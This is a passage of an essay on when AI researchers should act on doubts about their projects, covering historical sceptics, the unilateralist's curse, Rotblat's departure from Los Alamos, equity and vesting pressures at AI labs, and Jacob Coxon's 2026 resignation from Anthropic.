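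Lighthill put much of the blame on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. If a program has ten options at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 possible sequences and a ten-step plan has 10 billion. A program that could stack a few toy blocks might therefore be useless in a factory.

The obstacle was real, and Lighthill was right that the promises had failed. But he could not know how far cheaper computing, and networks that learn which options are worth examining, would get around it. The British government relied on his report when it ended support for AI research at most universities. That was a very broad response to evidence about the methods of the early 1970s, because a funder can stop paying for a stalled method and still support alternatives.

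As a doctoral student at MIT around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about a simulated table of coloured blocks. Asked to pick up a big red block, it would work out which block the user meant, clear whatever was on top and explain its actions afterwards. Many people saw it as a first step towards machines that understood language.

Winograd, influenced by conversations with Dreyfus and others, came to doubt that anyone could extend SHRDLU by the same methods. The program could handle words such as "it" because he had described its whole tiny world to it, but nobody could write down everything that speakers take for granted about the real world. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that programs built on explicit representations would not understand language as people do. Winograd stayed in computer science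 but turned to designing computers that help people work and communicate.

His change of mind deserves more weight than an outsider's criticism, because he knew which shortcuts his program relied on and was giving up the work that had made his name. His doubts about the method have held up well, since fluent language programs came from training on enormous amounts of text rather than from longer lists of hand-written facts. The broader claim is harder to assess. In one of his example sentences, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" means the councillors, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Researchers later built a test from sentences of this type, and large language models now get most of them right. That is impressive, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks understanding requires a life among other people.

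### Yann LeCun's departure from Meta

Yann LeCun, like Winograd, has the standing of a founder. His neural networks of the late 1980s are still used in phone cameras and medical scans, and he spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that he planned to leave and start a company, according to Smith (2025) in Fortune. The company, AMI, has reportedly raised $1 billion, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). AMI builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, partly by watching video.

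LeCun has given several reasons for leaving. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes a Financial Times interview in which he called large language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. He said that people at Meta would have liked him to keep this to himself, and that "My integrity as a scientist cannot allow me to do this." He also complained that product teams had passed over his group's ideas in favour of safe and proven ones. He objected to having Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old with no research experience, as his boss, and said that staying had become "politically difficult".

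Landymore, in *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, reads the same interview as mostly about LeCun's relations with Wang and with Meta's chief executive. Both readings are plausible, and neither affects whether LeCun is right about the technology. But he had so many reasons to resign that his resignation is weak evidence of how sure he was of the technical one. Founding a company on the opposite approach is stronger evidence. It also gives him a stake in the failure of language models, so he is no more neutral about them than their makers are.

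Yann LeCun has not softened his view since. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that the industry was heading for a dead end (NYU Courant, *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry*, 2026). That September he told an audience in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"*, 2026). His objection is purely about feasibility, and he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

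One of LeCun's arguments is that text leaves out much of what a child learns by watching the world. Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives the figures he uses to support it. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 100 terabytes in total.

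LeCun's comparison is weaker than it looks. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so counting raw bytes greatly overstates how much there is to learn. People blind from birth receive almost none of this data and reason as well as anyone else. The gap also depends on which model LeCun has in mind. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports that he has also put a typical model's training at 30 trillion tokens, which would be about 90 terabytes. Developers also now train many models on images as well as text.

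LeCun also told a podcast, according to Xataka, that a language model has a gigantic memory but does not invent new solutions. Recent results make this hard to maintain. No leading model scored 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% that September with the standard supporting software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026.

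These results are strong evidence against any forecast that such systems would stall on unfamiliar problems, but they don't show whether the systems can reach human-like intelligence. Puzzles and mathematics problems have clear goals and checkable answers, while LeCun's doubts are mainly about understanding the physical world. A system that passed both tests could still be unable to tidy a kitchen it had never seen.

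The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also shows how much depends on the software around the model, so LeCun could reply that the combination is no longer just a language model. But if he can give that reply after every success, nothing could refute his claim. He could make it testable by naming a task, a date and the kinds of system that count. He is more guarded about his own approach, saying, "Maybe there is an obstacle we're not seeing yet".

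Four famous cases can't provide an error rate for sceptics, since nobody remembers most of the researchers who quietly gave up on a method. But Dreyfus, Lighthill and Winograd were most reliable about the faults of methods that people had already tried, and less reliable about what later methods, or computers in general, could do. A researcher who has spent three years on a method may be fairly sure that it has stalled, but she has much weaker grounds for saying that nobody will find another.

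### When one mistaken insider is enough

She should also consider how many colleagues are asking the same question. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on her own judgement, the step happens whenever the most enthusiastic member favours it. The same problem arises when any one member can spoil something valuable, except that the most pessimistic member then decides the outcome.

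Suppose a project is sound, and any one of 20 insiders could wreck it by denouncing it in public. None of them is selfish or unusually careless, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the project hopeless. The chance that all 20 avoid this mistake is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one makes it is about 64%. With 50 insiders, it would be about 92%.

The calculation assumes that the insiders make mistakes independently. Colleagues who read the same results and talk to the same people will tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 were always wrong together, the chance would fall back to 5%. Shared errors can also hide a real problem, because 19 colleagues who believe in a project for the same bad reason provide little more reassurance than one.

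Another assumption is that a single person can do the damage. This is rarely true of resignation, since most projects can lose one researcher and carry on. The assumption fits much better when a researcher releases a secret or makes an accusation that frightens off the project's main funder.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people act alone less often, so that the group no longer acts too readily. People can follow it by sharing data and reasoning before deciding, or each can assume her estimate is the most extreme in the group and correct for that. In one of their models, if only one person can act, she should go ahead if she estimates the action's value to be above zero. If four people could each act alone, each should wait until her estimate is at least the size of a typical error. People can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution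 while keeping their own opinions.

An anonymous poll of colleagues can give strong evidence about whether a project can work. Suppose that each of the 20 insiders has a 5% chance of seriously doubting a sound project and a 30% chance of seriously doubting a hopeless one, again independently. If exactly one of them reports serious doubt, that result is about 55 times more likely for a sound project than for a hopeless one. If exactly six do, it is about 650 times more likely for a hopeless one. Somebody has to ask the question, because silence in a meeting may only mean that nobody wants to speak first.

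A poll of current staff can miss the strongest doubters, who may already have left. Bostrom and colleagues point out a similar flaw in a vote among people able to carry out a plan, which leaves out those who thought it a bad idea and never acquired the means. A researcher can correct for this in a staff poll by also asking former colleagues and outside experts, as far as confidentiality allows.

Whistleblowing is a problem for the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the relevant vote might include outsiders who would have wanted to know. They concede that acting alone may on the whole have turned out well in the past, though they suspect that the successes are easier to remember. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly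 Good* cites this concession as a reason to reject their advice.

A rule that makes people more hesitant to speak can make matters worse when other pressures already keep them quiet. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and it seems a serious limit on their advice to employees, who may lose their income and shares by speaking.

Institutions can also correct some mistakes. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Similarly, other people can check an internal memo about a doubtful AI project before anyone acts on it.

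Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups. The curse applies to developers at least as much as to their critics. If five companies each decide for themselves whether a dangerous system is safe to release, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. A researcher who raises a safety objection at that company works against the curse.

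### From declining work to making an accusation

The confidence a researcher needs depends on the loss each possible mistake would cause. Let *p* be the probability that she is right, *S* the loss if she is right but does nothing, and *F* the loss if she acts and is wrong. Acting is better when *p* × *S* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *S*).

A researcher needs little confidence that a project cannot work before she declines to join it. If she is wrong, she loses an interesting assignment and the team has to find someone else. She might reasonably decline even a project she thinks will probably succeed, if she has a better use for the next five years.

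Resigning has more serious consequences, but the researcher usually bears most of them herself, so she doesn't owe anyone a higher standard of proof. Someone with another job offer can leave over doubts that would not justify resigning for a colleague whose visa depends on the job. A researcher needs to be surer if her leaving would put people at risk, for instance because she is the only engineer who understands the emergency shutdown.

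A public statement of doubt can lose other people money and damage their reputations, and most readers can't check it. A researcher therefore has reason to state her confidence accurately, including whether she has a proof that the project cannot work, sees no way it could work, or only knows of no plan for making it work. If she thinks failure is 60% likely, she can say so, since people would miss useful information if she waited until she was certain. She would mislead them if she claimed to be certain already.

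Accusing managers of deceiving the public requires much more, including a different kind of evidence. A researcher could be 99% sure that a project will fail and still have no grounds for calling anyone dishonest, because her managers may sincerely disagree. LeCun made this sort of accusation when he said that Meta's published results for its Llama 4 model were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A record of which model was used for each benchmark would be evidence for that claim, and his opinion of language models has no bearing on it.

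A researcher generally needs to be more confident to make an accusation than to decline work, but this order can change if a mistake would do little harm or silence would do a lot. Suppose that an engineer on an AI ambulance system thinks there is a 20% chance that it will miss heart attacks. More tests would cost $1 million, and if she is right and says nothing, the harm, including deaths, is equivalent to $50 million. Asking for the tests makes sense at any probability above about 2%, so her 20% is enough. If a false public accusation would destroy the company and also do $50 million of harm, she would need to be more than 50% sure before making one.

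At 20%, she has good reason to write the memo and, if her managers ignore it, to go to a regulator who can examine the system in private. She doesn't yet have enough evidence to denounce the company. If the project can only waste money, silence does less harm, and she can wait for better evidence. But waiting is risky when several people share the doubt, because each may take the others' silence as a sign that they have checked and found nothing wrong.

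## What keeps researchers on a project they no longer believe in?

A researcher who is sure enough of her doubts to resign may still stay for years. She may have a good argument for staying, but several pressures could keep her there even without one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, later recorded the reasons his colleagues gave for staying.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

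Rotblat, a Pole who worked under James Chadwick at the University of Liverpool, followed Chadwick in 1944 to Los Alamos, the bomb project's laboratory in New Mexico. He had convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to stop Germany from using one. Four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), he explained for the first time why he left.

In *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from that article on a museum's website, Rotblat dated his first shock to March 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but he felt that this aim betrayed an ally who was losing thousands of people every day in the war against Germany. Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race. Rotblat could also see that the work was taking the Americans so long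 that the Germans were unlikely to finish first.

Rotblat still stayed for most of the year. In a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled being "very unhappy" about the work but unable to rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up their own project, he asked to leave. He had no doubt that the bomb could work, but it no longer served the only purpose for which he was willing to build it.

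The laboratory's intelligence chief then showed Chadwick a thick dossier that made Rotblat out to be a spy. Rotblat had supposedly arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had in fact met someone in Santa Fe, for reasons unconnected with the project. Chadwick had allowed the visits, but they broke a security rule, which left Rotblat vulnerable. However, the agents had included dates and conversations that he could easily disprove, and the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless.

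The chief still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. On the way, a box with his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and nobody ever found it. According to Digital Commonwealth's summary of a later interview, the American authorities nearly stopped him from leaving. The order to keep quiet made a resignation on principle look like a family matter, so colleagues with similar doubts could learn nothing from it.

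*Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash Conferences, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. He wondered why the others stayed, since many had joined mainly because of Germany. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity: colleagues wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the first test. Others put off that debate until peace came because they believed the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

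The curious scientists planned to speak up once they had an answer, but by then they would also have built a working weapon. The test took place on 16 July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

Rotblat gathered these reasons in conversations before he announced his departure and in others long afterwards. He gave no numbers, and people explaining an old decision may choose the most respectable motive. His account is therefore good evidence that scientists had these reasons, but weak evidence of which were common. He also wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently another time. He spent the rest of his career on medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed the nuclear threat.

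### How ordinary professionals come to do harmful work

Curiosity, deference and fear for one's career also appear in a longer list by the psychologist Craig Summers and the sociologist Eric Markusen. In *Computers, Ethics, and Collective Violence* (1992), they asked how decent, well-trained computer professionals could contribute to large-scale destruction. They were thinking mainly of nuclear weapons.

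Some of the mechanisms that keep people on a project operate in their own thinking. In dissociation, people keep troubling knowledge apart from daily life. For example, when an interviewer asked the wife of a nuclear-plant worker whether her husband ever talked about making bombs, she described the good pay and benefits, then said he "never did go into that". In rationalisation, people adjust their values, or their estimate of the danger, to fit what they are already doing.

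Large organisations make it easier to stay on a project by dividing the work. An engineer at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory said that the people in physics designed the weapons and he didn't. Four engineering students with summer jobs there agreed that nobody could contribute enough in a few months to feel personally responsible. Staff who question instructions may also lose status or a promotion. Summers and Markusen used the term "amoral rationality" for being so preoccupied with doing a job well that one doesn't ask whether anyone should do it. Interesting technical problems also keep people working, and the people affected by the work are often far away.

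Summers and Markusen thought that people take harmful jobs because they need the income, and that these habits of mind only hide the conflict afterward. They explained the choice to take such a job as a trap, in which a small reward now leads to a larger loss later. The trap is "social" when other people bear much of the loss, and "temporal" when the person who took the reward bears it.

Researchers may stay on a project they no longer believe in because people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. In a formula common in research on delayed rewards, a reward of size *A* that arrives after a delay *D* feels like *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 0.1 per month. A researcher can collect $250,000 in shares by staying one more month, or leave now for other work that, after a year, will bring a reward she values at $400,000. The shares feel like about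 $227,000 and the other work like about $182,000, so she stays. If she had compared the same two options a year earlier, they would have felt like about $109,000 and $118,000, and she would have chosen to leave.

Because of this reversal, Summers and Markusen suggest committing early. Before she joins, or while the next payment is still far off, a researcher could write down what would make her leave. She could also tell a friend, who would remember it even if she later wanted to forget.

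The evidence for the theory is weak, as Summers and Markusen admitted. They drew on interviews, memoirs and laboratory work, and wrote that almost nobody had tried to measure such choices in real life. Their comparisons with doctors in Nazi death camps and programmers in apartheid South Africa show that ordinary professionals can contribute to terrible things, but not how often the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. The theory also fits researchers who think their project is unsafe better than those who think it cannot work. Someone who thinks her project is merely hopeless risks no catastrophe by staying, and the later loss is mostly her own working years and other people's money.

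### Shares, bonuses and paid notice

At AI companies, the immediate financial reward for staying can be very large. A $2 million share grant might vest evenly over four years, or about $42,000 a month, with a six-month cliff. A researcher who leaves in month four gets nothing, while one who leaves at month six gets $250,000. The pressure to stay is greatest just before the cliff, when a few more weeks are worth that $250,000. It continues afterward, because a researcher who leaves at month six still gives up $1.75 million in unvested shares.

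A cliff also discourages new staff from arguing, because a manager can save the company their shares by dismissing them in month five. OpenAI seems to have recognised a similar problem, and it dropped its cliff so that new employees would take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received their first shares, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. xAI had made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg Law. Without a cliff, the researcher in the example would leave in month four with about $167,000.

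The cost of leaving can rise even if nobody changes the terms, because companies usually grant a fixed number of shares or options. (An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set when the company grants it.) If the share price triples in the researcher's first year, the three-quarters of her grant that she doesn't yet own will be worth $4.5 million instead of $1.5 million. Anthropic's value has risen even more steeply. In February 2026 the company was planning a sale of employees' shares that valued it at $350 billion or more, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 billion valuation*. When it listed its shares on a stock exchange that November, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The price of each share rose less steeply than the company's value if Anthropic issued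 more shares in between.

Anthropic's IPO filing shows how much its staff stood to lose by leaving. Holders of its options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The remaining $46 billion depended on people continuing to work there. The company had about 5,300 employees by then, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, so at least four in five had joined within the previous 21 months. On an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, none of these newer employees would yet own half of their first grant.

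Employers can also offer a retention grant, which is extra pay, in cash or shares, that an employee receives only by staying for a further period. Some companies make one when an earlier grant has nearly vested or when a rival tries to hire the employee. According to Mint's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*, Meta offered some top researchers packages of $300 million in 2025, and that August OpenAI gave some staff one-time bonuses, a few worth millions of dollars.

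Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so many employees wait for the company to arrange a sale to outside investors. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. OpenAI had made staff wait two years before selling. FrenchWeb's *IA : la liquidité des stock-options reconfigure la bataille des talents entre leaders* reports that Anthropic limited its 2026 sale to people with a minimum length of service, and describes such sales as a way to keep staff as well as attract them. According to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion.

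The prospect of selling their shares can keep people on a project until the sale, after which they are free to leave. A researcher with $10 million in unvested shares may feel that she can't resign over a principle, while a colleague with $10 million in the bank can afford to. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo raised the possibility in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees would now leave.

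Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company's annual results. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, these limits also apply to former employees, so they don't give a researcher a reason to stay. They may have more influence on what she says after leaving, because a public warning that lowers the share price costs her money as long as much of her wealth is in the company's shares.

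An employer may put a departing researcher on paid notice, keeping her on its payroll for months on condition that she doesn't work for a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to such terms for up to a year. A researcher on these terms loses no income, but a year is a long time to be away from a field that changes every few months. This is a much stronger reason to stay for someone who wants to join a rival than for someone who wants to leave AI altogether.

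All these figures measure what people would lose by leaving, not how many stay because of it. Some of the best evidence on how many stay comes from chief executives. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) studied American companies that let their executives' options vest early because accounting rules had changed, and found that voluntary departures by chief executives became about three times as common. Researchers at AI companies are younger and can find other work more easily, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller. Unvested shares clearly don't stop everyone from leaving, since Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before his had vested.

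### Escalation of commitment

Money that hasn't yet vested gives people a reason to stay. People also stay because of what they have already put in, even though they can't recover it. Management researchers call this escalation of commitment, and Barry Staw's 1976 experiment *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* is the classic demonstration.

Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at an imaginary company. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. The other half read that an earlier executive had made the choice. All the students then saw figures for the next five years, in which the chosen division had either improved or declined. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two.

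Students who had made the first choice themselves and then saw it fail gave that division about $13 million of the new money. The other three groups averaged between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Students who had inherited the same failing choice saw the same figures and gave about $3.6 million less, so the business case for putting more money into a struggling division, which may be a good one, can't explain the difference. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing decision when they need to justify having made it.

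The students were spending imaginary money, and the experiment lasted less than an hour. Staw, Barsade and Koput later found a similar pattern in 132 Californian banks, which were more likely to recognise bad loans as losses after senior managers had left. Newcomers presumably found it easier to acknowledge other people's mistakes.

Mark Keil applied the idea to software. His 1995 case study *Pulling the Plug* followed an expert system, the kind of rule-based AI that Parnas distrusted. A computer company built the system to help its sales staff choose parts that worked together, and kept paying for it for more than a decade although few of the sales staff used it. Keil found several reasons for this. Managers' public reputations were tied to the project, an earlier system of the same type had succeeded, and each new version seemed likely to solve the problem.

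To learn how common this was, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed auditors of information systems and received 579 usable replies. Between 30% and 40% of the projects they described had escalated to some degree. Of the several explanations the researchers compared, including self-justification, the "completion effect", in which people push harder as a goal seems to come within reach, best distinguished the projects that escalated from those that didn't. An auditor who already knows how a project ended may remember its managers as more stubborn than they were, so the survey could overstate the problem. Keil and other colleagues ran matching experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore. In all three countries, people were more willing to continue a troubled software project when more of the budget had already been spent.

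Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles (2012) combined the results of 35 years of escalation research in a meta-analysis and confirmed that both personal responsibility and money already spent make people more likely to persist. The basic effect is therefore well established, though much of the evidence comes from hypothetical decisions.

These findings apply most directly to the people who launched a project and control its budget. A junior researcher has less to justify, but she may have spent three years on a method and turned down other offers to do it. The completion effect could also keep her on the project. If its leaders always say that the breakthrough is two years away, she can believe for a decade that the work is nearly finished. She might ask instead whether she would join the project today, knowing what she knows now.

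### Keeping mum

Doubts would do more to stop bad projects if they reached the people in charge. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described a general reluctance to pass on unwelcome news, which they called the "mum effect". In their experiment, participants learned that another student should phone home about good or bad news. They were more willing to tell him which kind it was when it was good, even though they had not caused the news and had nothing to lose.

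Employees who report bad news have something to lose, because the person who receives it often decides their pay. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) asked software project managers about the status reports they wrote for their superiors. By their own account, the managers biased 60% of the reports, and they made projects look better than they were twice as often as they made them look worse. People tend to understate this kind of behaviour in surveys, so the true figure may be higher.

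Small distortions add up in a hierarchy. Suppose a researcher tells her team leader that a method has stalled, and the message has to pass through four managers to reach the chief executive. If each has an 80% chance of passing it on without softening it, it will arrive intact only about 41% of the time. This can happen without any of them telling an outright lie, as when one manager writes "challenges remain" and another moves the problem to an appendix.

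Employees are sometimes more open with outsiders than with their own managers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. It cites earlier research in which employees told outside reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. But it also lists self-censorship as a risk of such reviews, and an employee who expects her manager to read the final report has good reason to be careful about what she says.

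The mum effect, people's reluctance to pass on bad news, also keeps researchers on a project by hiding how many others doubt it. Parnas's colleagues told him privately that nobody would ever build the missile-defence software, but the programme continued as if they believed in it.

### Belief, loyalty, visas and reputation

Nobody seems to have published a survey of staff at frontier AI companies about whether they still believe in their projects and why they stay. Evidence about the remaining pressures comes from other workplaces or from individual stories.

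The first of these pressures can remove the conflict, because people tend to believe what suits them. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) measured this in an experiment on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Pairs of participants read the same case file, predicted what a judge would award, and then tried to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. 28% of pairs failed to agree when they learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Participants had the same interests in both conditions, so the difference must have come from how they read the evidence.

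Most researchers read the internal evidence about an AI company's prospects after they have accepted its shares. If the experiment is any guide, they will tend to interpret that evidence in the company's favour without intending to deceive anyone. People who have left may make the opposite error, because their departure will look foolish if the project later succeeds.

Loyalty to colleagues may matter more than what a researcher would lose by leaving. Meyer and colleagues (2002) combined studies of many kinds of employees and found a correlation of −0.17 between emotional attachment to an organisation and actually leaving it. The correlation was −0.10 for the feeling that they would lose too much by leaving. Both are weak, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Few of those employees had millions of dollars in unvested shares, so the comparison may not hold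 for AI researchers who do.

At an AI company, loyalty to colleagues and financial interest can be almost impossible to separate. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned. Many said they were standing by their colleagues. They were also waiting for a share sale, at a company valuation of $86 billion, that the crisis had put at risk.

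Evidence on professional identity is mostly anecdotal. A researcher known for a method risks losing her standing as an expert if she gives it up. Winograd's change of mind about his own program is memorable partly because it is unusual. In his February 2026 letter of resignation from Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma wrote that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. That is one person's impression, though he was well placed to form it.

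Secrecy makes doubts harder to test. A researcher who isn't allowed to describe her results to outsiders can't ask an independent expert whether she has misread them, and an exit agreement may stop her from telling her next employer why she left. Secrecy can also comfort researchers. Summers and Markusen quote the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb and was thankful that nobody told him everything. By contrast, Mint reports that Anthropic requires most employees to schedule share sales well in advance, partly so that executives can discuss sensitive business information with them more openly.

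Foreign staff who leave a job may have to leave the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled employees, usually has 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Hunt and Xie (2019) found that temporary visa holders in the United States changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar American workers. But they changed jobs more often around the time they received permanent residence, which suggests that waiting for it had kept some of them in their jobs.

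That study covers graduates in general, and nobody has published a comparable one of AI researchers. Anthropic named visa decisions that could affect its employees among the risks in its listing documents, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. The company feared political retaliation for its public positions. An employee with an uncertain visa has a similar worry on a smaller scale, and a quarrel with her sponsor could make it worse.

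Fear of blacklisting is the hardest of these pressures to check, because an employer who rejects a critic rarely gives the reason. It was already on Rotblat's list in the 1940s. Blacklisting is plausible in frontier AI, where a handful of companies offer most of the best-equipped jobs and their senior people know one another. Technology employers have colluded over hiring before. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit one another's staff. Those agreements restricted ordinary employees who wanted better pay, so they don't prove that anyone blacklists critics. But a researcher can fear blacklisting without proof, and she can reduce the risk by leaving quietly.

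## Can it be right to stay?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two of his colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, soon agreed publicly that the danger was real, and both stayed. The three men describe the risk in much the same way but disagree about what a researcher should do in response.

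### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, which he joined in 2023. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, and switched to safety research a week before he resigned. He still had what he called a "feeling of impending doom" after the switch.

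Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because employees own none until they have worked there for six, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He still held shares in OpenAI. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

Coxon told Axios that he expected the pressure to race to make Anthropic cut corners eventually, though he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He did not accuse the company of faking its safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later insisted on television that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026) reports that Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. He also rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

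Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, writes that Coxon called on other employees to follow his lead. But in the passage she quotes, he only urged researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down, which they can do without resigning. In a radio interview two days after his post, he said that colleagues who stay to make the technology safer may be right, and that "maybe it's a mistake to just leave" (transcribed in WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue*, 2026).

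Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

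Hubinger did not say in that reply why he stays. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* suggests that he finds the argument about competitors a good enough reason, but this is the journalist's inference. His job may be a better clue. Since 2024 he has led a team that tries to prove that Anthropic's own safety techniques don't work, according to Exame's *Ele foi contratado para achar falhas no Claude* (2026). In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he called most current models "pretty well aligned" and said he was very worried about future ones. Someone who believes the dangerous systems are still to come and is paid to find the faults first has a reason to stay that a pretraining researcher lacks.

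Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. He said that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He had also signed an open letter from AI company staff who wanted to slow down.

Other safety researchers with similar fears have left. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* reports that Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026 and wrote that his day job had been thinking about how to stop such a disaster. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

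### George the chemist and the bandits' beans

People who stay often say that if they left, someone worse would take the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote the best-known story about this argument in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no work. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the post will go to a man without his scruples, who will push the research along faster.

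A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this makes George as responsible for what the other man would do as for what he does himself. It also treats his opposition to the weapons as one more preference, which he should drop whenever other people's plans mean that acting on it would have worse consequences. Williams thought George would lose his integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and his deepest convictions.

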